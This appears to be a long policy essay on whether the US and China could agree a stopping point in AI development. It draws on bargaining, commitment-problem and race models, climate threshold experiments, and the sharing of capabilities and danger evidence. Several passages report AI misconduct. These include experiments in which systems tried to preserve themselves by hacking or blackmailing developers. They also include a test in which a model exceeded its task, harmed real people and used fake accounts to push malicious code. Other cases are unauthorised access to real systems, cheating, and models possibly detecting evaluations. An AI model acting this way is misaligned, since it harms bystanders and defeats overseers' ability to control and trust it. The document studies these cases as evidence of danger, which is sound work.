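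This result requires the two governments to start with different beliefs, since with the same prior and the same view of the tests they would always reach the same conclusion. They must also doubt the tests in a particular way. If each considers large departures from the expected accuracy extremely improbable, as under a bell curve, small doubts leave only small disagreements. Lasting disagreement requires them to consider such departures somewhat more likely. Even when the governments end up far apart, Acemoglu and colleagues find that their beliefs can stay close together for a long time first, as they do after ten tests in the example. Governments could use that period to make a deal, but it might be short because laboratories can run thousands of automated tests quickly.

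### Comparing arguments at length

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI. It brought together 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The two groups debated the risk and worked together to find questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

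The median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent at the start and 20 percent by the end. The median sceptic stayed close to 0.1 percent. Participants proposed questions such as whether independent evaluators would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30 percent, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing.

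AI has advanced so far since 2023 that these estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The 22 volunteers, who argued in good faith, are also a poor stand-in for two governments. But neither group had military secrets to protect or concessions to win, so they had few of the usual reasons to conceal or bluff, and the gap between their estimates persisted. That is better evidence for different priors than anything in the formal models. Yildiz's theory is somewhat encouraging, because people who expect so little from the next few years of evidence have little reason to wait for it before making a deal.

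Public estimates by prominent figures vary just as widely. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites several from a Wikipedia list of people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance at 50 percent and Yann LeCun at zero, although both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the same technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 percent, but he includes deliberate misuse, so the estimates do not all measure the same risk. One person's estimate can also change a lot. Dan Hendrycks, who later helped to propose MAIM, raised his from 20 to 80 percent in 2023.

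### Three incompatible views of advanced AI

A single percentage doesn't show how differently people imagine the future. Amadori and colleagues sort experts' public statements into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Under the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligence, which will probably kill them all or permanently deprive them of power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much of the work people do, bringing large benefits or serious unemployment, but states and economies will remain recognisable.

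Believers in dominance and believers in extinction both expect superintelligence soon, and both expect automated research to speed up progress dramatically. They also agree that nobody could restrain a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with its operators'. They disagree about whether researchers will learn how to give it the right goals in time. Supporters of the replacement doctrine hold the widest range of views. Many think that today's methods will not produce human-level AI without further scientific breakthroughs, while others expect rapid progress but doubt that it will overturn world politics.

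The three could agree that an experiment took place and still disagree about what it shows. Amadori and colleagues mention experiments in which AI systems tried to preserve themselves by hacking or by blackmailing their developers, though the systems were not capable enough to succeed. Someone who expects extinction sees this as an early case of behaviour that will one day be fatal. A believer in dominance may see a fault that engineers must fix before a rival builds something stronger. A believer in replacement may see a defective product, or an artificial experiment that shows little about ordinary use.

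The doctrines also imply different danger thresholds. People who hold the extinction doctrine place the threshold below superintelligence. Those who hold the dominance doctrine place it higher, or expect research to raise it before anyone reaches it. Those who hold the replacement doctrine may see no threshold worth negotiating over, and may be baffled by a proposal to stop at one. Amadori and colleagues warn that a country convinced of the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop others from developing advanced AI. A country that expected only replacement would have little idea what its rival feared, and would consider such measures unnecessary and provocative.

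Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between the categories. They place Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, partly under replacement because both have written essays in which AI does most jobs while the world order survives, but both also predict dramatic progress within a few years. The four writers work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, so they have a stake in how readers see the debate. They classify individual experts rather than governments, and a government may contain all three views at once.

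### What Washington and Beijing say about losing control

The American government talks about AI mainly as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". According to a September 2026 New York Times headline that they cite, he said a smart president is all that's needed to rein in AI. He has also said that AI's critics raise scenarios that will not happen. These two remarks suggest that he thinks the danger threshold is very far off or doesn't exist. Other parts of the American government have said different things. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence. The administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged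 how little people understand about the inner workings of the most advanced systems and called for research on how to control them.

Chinese official documents have mentioned loss of control more directly. In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that listed, among future risks, AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize power from people. The Chinese experts who warned against an AI race expressed a similar worry. But a standards committee and a group of experts do not speak for China's leaders, and a country can list a risk without expecting it soon.

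The two governments have also begun to discuss the subject. Their planned dialogue on superintelligence implies that both consider the risk worth some of their officials' time. The agreement on military decisions that Bessent described is weaker evidence of concern about the risk, since a government could support it while believing that AI will always obey whoever is in charge.

None of these statements shows what either leadership privately believes. "Whoever wins AI, wins" could express the dominance doctrine or just a hope of selling more chips and software than China does. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which would mean many have no considered view of the threshold. Delaney noted doubts about language models among influential people in China, but those doubts don't show what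 Xi Jinping's advisers tell him.

Neither government appears to have published a danger threshold, meaning a capability level beyond which it believes people would lose control of AI. Officials may have no firm estimate. If they do, they have a reason to keep it secret, because a cautious government that named its threshold would reveal how far its rival could go before meeting serious resistance.

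## The case that agreeing on the danger would not be enough

Suppose Washington and Beijing each published a danger threshold and the two matched. In the bargaining model, a stopping point would then exist however little they would lose in a conflict. But each government would still have to believe that the other would stop there. People who explain wars by commitment problems expect this to be harder than agreeing on the threshold.

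### Promises that a stronger state could break

Private information is a poor explanation for some wars. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that both sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength and resolve after a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Better information did not prevent war in 1939 either. British leaders were unsure for years how much Hitler wanted, and made ever larger concessions to try to satisfy him. They went to war after they became more confident about his aims, because he wanted more than they would concede. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

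Powell traces many such failures to the kind of power shift that Fearon described. To appease its rival, a rising state would have to promise years of concessions, but it would have little reason to keep making them once it was strong.

In one version of Powell's model, two patient states dispute a territory, and a war would destroy a fraction d of its value. One state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. The other attacks first if

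Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the fighting destroys. If a war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, an increase of more than 25 percentage points in the rising state's chance of winning is enough to cause one. If the rising state is about to go from an even chance of winning to certain victory, its rival attacks unless a war would destroy at least a third of the value. Both states already know all these numbers, so sharing information would not help them avoid war.

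Delaney's example of a commitment problem is Ukraine. It might accept losing some territory in exchange for a ceasefire, but without security guarantees it could not rule out Russia taking more a few years later. Other countries can usually restrain a treaty-breaker a little by cutting back trade and military cooperation, but this would not work against a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney argues that most governments would much prefer a rival's superintelligence to risking a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the wealth and not dominate anyone. Because the rival cannot guarantee this, other governments may have a self-interested case for attacking before it builds superintelligence.

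Two governments would face this problem even if both thought superintelligence was perfectly controllable, because the argument doesn't depend on losing control of AI. If they agreed on a danger threshold, they would still face the problem at any lower capability level where a lead might be decisive.

Delaney hopes that AI might make promises more believable, either through much better lie detection or through systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others. But a rival would trust such systems only if it were sure that nobody could retrain them later.

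The speed of the shift also matters. Powell considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the states can avoid war through a long series of small concessions. War becomes certain only if a single concession would improve the other side's chances by more than about d/(1 − d), the same limit as before. A halt in AI development could be this kind of concession for the leading state, because it might let its rival catch up. Governments could adjust their bargain along the way if a lead in AI turned into military power gradually, but they would not have time if automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one within months. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are also relevant, because if nuclear arsenals remain usable, a lead in AI shifts the odds less and a war destroys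 more, both of which make a preventive attack less attractive.

Powell also argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems. There is always some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting, but neither can rely on the other to honour it. The earlier example of a sharp danger threshold fits this description, because the payment that could settle the dispute would depend on trust.

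### Hidden programmes and preventive attacks

Powell's declining state can see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study shifts that a state causes by investing in its armed forces, which they consider more common than large, rapid shifts caused by economic growth. If the rival can observe the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the state knows that a build-up would provoke a preventive attack and so does not invest. If the investment is hard to detect, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

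An example with invented numbers shows how both could happen in AI. Suppose state A gains 30 from a secret project to build superintelligence if B fails to notice it in time, and loses 20 if B notices and attacks. A starts the project if it thinks B has less than a 60 percent chance of noticing. Suppose also that B loses 15 if it attacks and 50 if it lets the project succeed. B then attacks on suspicion alone if it thinks the chance that the project exists is above 30 percent. If B puts that chance at 40 percent, it attacks even though A has probably kept its promise.

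Commitment therefore also depends on information, but of a different kind from the evidence discussed so far. Two governments could share every test result they had about loss of control, and neither would know whether the other was running an undeclared project. If Arnold is right to doubt how well states can observe each other's AI progress, that is a bigger obstacle to keeping an agreement than to reaching one.

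Transparency keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's model only because a preventive attack is a credible threat. That threat may not be credible against a country with nuclear weapons. A government that watched a nuclear-armed rival openly break an agreement might decide that racing was safer than attacking.

### A race that both sides would rather avoid

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), leaves out war and models only whether two countries would race. Each country chooses between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. That country receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one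 accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger from misuse, loss of control or a great-power conflict.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). It will accelerate whatever its rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this holds for both countries, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, but both end up worse off than if neither had. When c is larger than the left side, they are in a coordination game. Restraint by both becomes stable, because neither gains by accelerating first. A race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to do the same.

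Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, which makes the left side 1.6. Suppose a bold state puts the cost of acceleration at 1 and a cautious state puts it at 3.

| What happens | Value to the bold state (c = 1) | Value to the cautious state (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates and its rival holds back | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It holds back and its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

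The bold state does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. The cautious state would hold back if its rival did, but it can see that its rival will not. Both therefore race. The bold state values this outcome at 5 and the cautious state values it at 3, although each would have valued mutual restraint at 6.

Giving the two states different values of c extends the model. Abraham and colleagues assume that both states perceive the benefits and risks the same way, and they leave differing perceptions to future work.

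In the extension, mutual restraint is stable only if even the bolder state fears acceleration more than it values a head start. The size of the disagreement matters less. If both states put c at 1, they would agree completely and still race. If one put it at 3 and the other at 9, they would disagree more than in the table, yet each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

Optimism about winning makes matters worse. If the bold state gives itself a 70 percent chance of being first when both accelerate, it values the race at 6.6 (0.7 × 10 plus 0.3 × 2, less 1) and prefers it to mutual restraint, which it values at 6. It would then no longer accept even a perfectly enforced agreement without some compensation. This assumes that restraint would leave it with only an even chance of being first. If it expected to keep its 70 percent chance at the slower pace, it would value restraint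 at 7.6 and still want an agreement. A leading state may therefore care a great deal about whether a halt would preserve its lead or let its rival catch up.

Agreeing that AI is very dangerous would greatly reduce the need for trust between two states, but would not remove it. A state that holds back gives up 1.6 of its expected prize whatever its rival does, and it avoids the cost c only if its rival also holds back. So it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1.6/c. If both states put c at 3, each needs to be at least 53 percent confident that the other will hold back. If both put it at 16, 10 percent is enough.

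Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer contest in which countries choose their pace each round and AGI might arrive in any round. Suppose both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, and their income before AGI arrives is the same at either pace. With the numbers above, even the bold state holds back as long as AGI has less than a 62.5 percent chance of arriving before the next round, because accelerating would give it a head start for only one round, followed by a permanent race.

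A round in this model is effectively the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. A state that expects its rival to catch it within a month has much less to gain from cheating than one that could hide a project for years. This is more hopeful than Fearon's story of the two gunslingers, because a country that falls behind for a month can usually still respond, unless a month is long enough for its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Restraint is also harder if faster development brings larger gains before AGI arrives, as AI companies probably expect.

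### Why similar models reach different conclusions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that states are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so each should prefer to hold back as long as its rival does. The RAND coordination game has the same structure. They derive this from two assumptions that advocates of a race already make: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. If so, a rival might go to war to prevent a project from succeeding. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own developers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it might escape every democratic check at home.

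In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. From this they argue that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the 11 percent threshold depends on payoffs chosen for illustration, and the bold state in the RAND example would not accept them. If it valued racing alone more than mutual restraint, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

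In their example, the United States accepts a 10 percent risk of losing control because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will otherwise build superintelligence, and it considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control. An agreement would have to make holding back the safer choice, which it would do if inspections could bring the chance of a secret Chinese project below 10 percent.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and his co-authors vary the harm from losing control. Each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but is less likely to if its rival races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe for everyone. The harm from that catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the benefit of winning safely, which is set at 1.

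For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6, which they call Preemption. (The RAND example also has a 1.6, but this is a coincidence because the two models use different units.) From 1.6 to about 8.9, each state pauses only if its rival does, which they call Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever its rival does, which they call Safe Harmony. A fourth case, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both chose the same strategy, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races to overtake it.

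A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier. If the loser kept 30 percent of the benefit, the two limits for equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and his co-authors also leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas appear to give the same result as the RAND example. If one state puts C at 1 and the other at 5, both states race.

They argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter that more than 30,000 people signed and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries made at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. The Trump administration's enthusiasm for removing regulation suggests that official concern can also fade.

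*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, reaches a bleaker conclusion about states that are already racing. A state that is ready to deploy its system assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy one that is just as dangerous. A catastrophe would hurt it equally in both cases, so that harm does not affect its choice between deploying and waiting.

Suppose the system is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other state, costs 4 to deploy, and has an 80 percent chance of remaining under control. Each state would lose 36 in a catastrophe. Deploying is then worth −3.2 (0.8 × 10, less 0.2 × 36, less 4), and letting the rival deploy is worth −7.2, so deploying is better by 4. If the loss from a catastrophe doubled, the values would be −10.4 and −14.4, and deploying would still be better by 4. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy despite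 an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments have an expected loss while the advantage of deploying over letting the rival deploy stays the same.

A state that trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts the chance of keeping control at 80 percent for its own system and 60 percent for its rival's, the advantage of deploying first rises from 4 to 11.2. Making the catastrophe twice as bad then raises that advantage to 18.4. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". Two governments that agree on how dangerous superintelligence is could race because of that danger, each convinced that the other would handle it carelessly.

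These results conflict less than they seem to. The RAND model contains the same cancellation, because once one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues ask whether states would start a race, whereas he asks what they would do during one. His result would change if a state that waited could expect its rival to wait too. Roussel and his co-authors instead make the danger depend on who wins, so a cautious state lowers it by staying in the contest, even if its rival races.

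| Model | What follows if one state holds back alone | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | The danger is the same, and its rival is more likely to win | Restraint becomes stable if each trusts the other |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Its survival depends on its rival | The case for restraint by both gets stronger |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | The danger falls, because it may still win safely | States pause if their rivals do, and eventually even if they do not |
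| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Its rival deploys instead | None, or more haste if each distrusts the other's safeguards |

It is hard to say in general which assumption is right. If the rival is months from success and careless, Tan's seems closest to the truth. If the cautious state has a long lead, it can slow down and still arrive first, as Roussel and his co-authors allow.

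Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, lets states sabotage each other, which none of these four models does. In his simplest game, the United States and China sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would bring them the most economic growth. Repeated play makes the contest less stable in his analysis, whereas it can support restraint in that of Abraham and colleagues. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions once he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. So in his model, as in most of the others, shared danger can help restrain rivals.

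### When nobody knows exactly where the threshold is

Governments might agree on exactly where the danger threshold lies, or only that it lies somewhere within a broad range. Experiments on climate change suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes these experiments as games in which each member of a group can pay from a personal fund to reduce imaginary emissions. If the group pays too little, it crosses a dangerous threshold and everyone suffers a heavy loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that fear of crossing a known threshold made it virtually certain that groups would act together to avoid it. This held even when the size of the loss was uncertain, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into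 a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

In an invented example, five players can each pay up to 20 coins, and each will lose 30 coins if the group's total falls short of a threshold. If everyone knows the threshold is 50 and the other four have paid 10 each, the fifth should also pay 10, because paying 9 would save one coin and lose 30. Nobody has to enforce an agreement to pay 10 each, since a player who breaks it loses more than they save. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

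Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each coin paid lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 1.5 coins to the whole group but only 0.3 of a coin to the player who pays it. Each player therefore does better by paying nothing, even though everyone would gain if everyone paid, and disaster is almost certain if nobody does.

In the example, behaviour should also change once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 30, for instance from 40 to 60. A coin is then worth paying, even though the players still do not know exactly where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested a prediction of this kind in the laboratory. They expected from theory to see success on one side of a dividing line and failure on the other, and their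 results strongly supported this.

An exactly known AI threshold would be a serious problem for the commitment view. If both governments were certain that people would lose control just above 60, neither would gain by secretly going to 61. Even an untrustworthy rival would stop at 60 to save itself, so the governments would not need to police the threshold. They would still have a commitment problem below 60, where a controllable system might give one state power over the other.

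Nobody has that sort of knowledge about AI. Two governments that had compared all their evidence might agree only that the threshold was somewhere between 40 and 80. Each further step would then bring a definite gain to the state that took it, while its rival would bear part of the added risk. Like the players facing a wide range, each might keep going even though both would prefer to stop.

The comparison with climate change is in some ways too pessimistic. A contest between the United States and China has only two main players, so each bears about half of any harm it does. If two players instead of five shared the total loss in the example, each would lose 75 coins, and paying would make sense for any range narrower than 75 rather than 30. The review of the climate experiments also reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing none.

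Other differences make cooperation harder on AI than in the climate games. A player who pays nothing in a climate game only keeps some money, but a state that continues AI development may gain power over those that have stopped. The experiments also compare groups whose members all face the same uncertainty, while governments would probably bring different estimates of the danger threshold to the negotiations. Players who do not know the odds may do worse still, though *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* finds that studies disagree about this. People who risk money in a laboratory may not behave like leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake. The experiments are better evidence about how uncertainty changes incentives than about what any government would do.

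How much governments would have to learn is also unclear. Climate Central reports Barrett's view that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall almost to zero, which he considers impossible. The later experiments are somewhat more encouraging and suggest that cooperation can survive limited uncertainty. In AI, how much uncertainty cooperation could survive would depend on how much each state expects to gain from another step and how much it fears losing control, and nobody has measured either.

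Uncertainty about who would win has the opposite effect. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to reach superintelligence lowers the two limits for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state has less reason to risk a sprint it doubts would succeed. If both results hold for real governments, evidence that narrowed down the danger threshold would make restraint easier and evidence that made one side confident of winning would make it harder, but a single test of an advanced system could provide both kinds of evidence.

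## Which kinds of information-sharing could restore a stopping point

Governments that disagree about AI could tell each other how capable their systems are, what evidence of danger they have, where they would draw the line, and whether they are keeping an agreement. Each of these disclosures affects a different part of the bargaining problem. In the model with a bold state A and a cautious state B, a stopping point exists if

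TA − TB ≤ cA/a + cB/b

Evidence of danger can move the two thresholds on the left. Knowledge of capabilities can change cA and cB, the losses each state expects from a conflict. Declaring a line and proving compliance change none of the terms. But declaring a line may help the states find a stopping point that already exists, and without proof of compliance, both states may be unwilling to rely on the point they agreed on.

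### How capable each side is

Two states could correct their mutual optimism about a conflict by seeing each other's capabilities. In the earlier example, a stop at 65 became acceptable to both once they agreed that the odds were even.

A state can prove that it has a capability by using it, but proving that it lacks one is harder because a weak performance might be deliberate. Demonstrations are therefore better at correcting a rival that underrates the state than one that overrates it. They also show the rival that a method works and is worth copying.

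Some evidence about the American and Chinese positions is public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared leading models on hacking and other cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap for downloadable models had been six to ten months. The comparison covers only released models, so the gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

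Learning that a race is close may make it more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

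With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, a team that knows only its own capability, x, has an equilibrium chance of winning of x − s, where s is its safety level. It maximizes s(x − s) by setting s to half of x, so stronger teams take more precautions. If each team also knows its rival's capability, the leader sets s equal to its lead, because the rival can drop every precaution to catch up and would win if s were any higher. With a lead of 0.2, the leader sets s at 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster.

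| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own capability | Risk of disaster if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 60% | 30% |

Sharing information makes the close races in the table more dangerous and the lopsided ones safer. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the risk is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both. If the teams didn't know even their own capabilities, the risk in this example would be zero, because cutting corners would gain them too little. Sharing can also reduce the average risk, which falls from 78 to 67 percent if e and μ are both 0.5.

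In this model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score exceeds the other's by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20.

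When m is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, so two states that learn they are level have little reason to do it. A state that learns it is far behind may also stop taking risks, whereas one that only suspects it is behind might gamble. Openness is therefore safer than secrecy when m is low. When m is high, the smallest advantage can decide the race, and states that know they are level abandon their precautions. In the published simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, openness becomes riskier than secrecy once m passes 6. The difference can be small, as both risks approach about 49.5 percent when m grows without limit.

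Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race. But Sputnik's launch, which proved that the Soviet Union could put a satellite in orbit, led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme that he had been content to run slowly. These cases show how the mechanism could work but are too few to test it.

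A race to superintelligence could be highly decisive if automated research turned a lead of weeks into a permanent one. A gap of a few months between rivals would then be close to the model's worst case. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, defeat would matter less, so enmity in the model's sense would be lower and openness would be less dangerous.

Neither model lets the states negotiate. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future work and note that information may help more when states can base their behaviour on a rival's. Two governments that learned they were level in the race might race harder, or they might realise that neither could count on winning and agree to stop. It therefore seems safer to exchange information about capabilities during negotiations, when the governments have an alternative to racing.

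### What evidence each side has of danger

Of the four disclosures, only evidence of danger bears directly on the gap between TA and TB. Governments could exchange it through incident reports, shared testing methods or joint tests.

An incident report is most believable when it comes from a leader, since admitting a failure invites pressure to slow down. On 4 August 2026 AISI published a report on an incident in its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, deliberately gave it internet access, and ran it without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts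 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and according to XenoSpectrum, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could have been because of better training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. Better training would be a reason to place the danger threshold higher, but if the models detected the evaluation, their good behaviour in tests is almost worthless as evidence. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer the training explanation, but the two organisations disagreed even though they were not military rivals. If Washington and Beijing exchanged incident reports, they could establish what happened and still have a similar disagreement about what it meant.

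Preparing to share evidence can also uncover evidence that the sharer didn't know it had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed them in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no others as serious. The July disclosure was incomplete even though Anthropic had looked for more cases. Between rival governments, a correction like this might look like proof of an earlier cover-up.

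A public report can mislead readers by leaving out details, even if everything in it is true. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims that differ from what people intend. The reviewers, writing for METR, read the company's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

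Suppose a company's public report describes 20 cases of misbehaviour, of which the company's monitors caught 19. The internal version includes ten more cases, of which they caught four. A public reader would put the monitors' success rate at 95 percent, but it is 77 percent over all 30 cases. The company could have left out the ten cases to protect trade secrets, with no wish to deceive.

Jurkovic and colleagues still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their assessment gives two governments looking for a stopping point some evidence that the models of mid-2026 were below the danger threshold, but little idea of how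 far below. The main reason for reassurance will also disappear as models improve.

The usefulness of such a review also depends on the terms of access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A government is unlikely to give a rival's experts that kind of internal report, and the rival would probably not trust a review that the government could veto.

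Sharing a testing method requires less trust, because the government that receives it can try it on its own models. In May 2026 AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on evaluation practices and share research findings. The planned dialogue between the United States and China also includes testing methods. A shared test reveals little about either side's systems, but developers who know its contents can train models to pass it. A good test of hacking ability also helps a laboratory measure its progress at hacking. A common method may reduce disagreement about what a test result means, but each government still has to believe the results the other reports.

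Joint tests could help restore a stopping point, and the nearest existing examples involve companies. In 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which showed many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was not deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Anthropic went further that year by showing METR an unredacted draft of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes.

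Competing companies have also let the same third party assess them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies compete for customers, so rivalry alone does not rule out sharing evidence through a third party. But all four are American, and none has to worry that another will use a leak to plan a military attack.

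Tests can themselves do harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the August incident. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It was then able to resume most of its work. If a joint American and Chinese test affected real people in either country, each government might suspect the other of allowing it.

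### What tests can still settle

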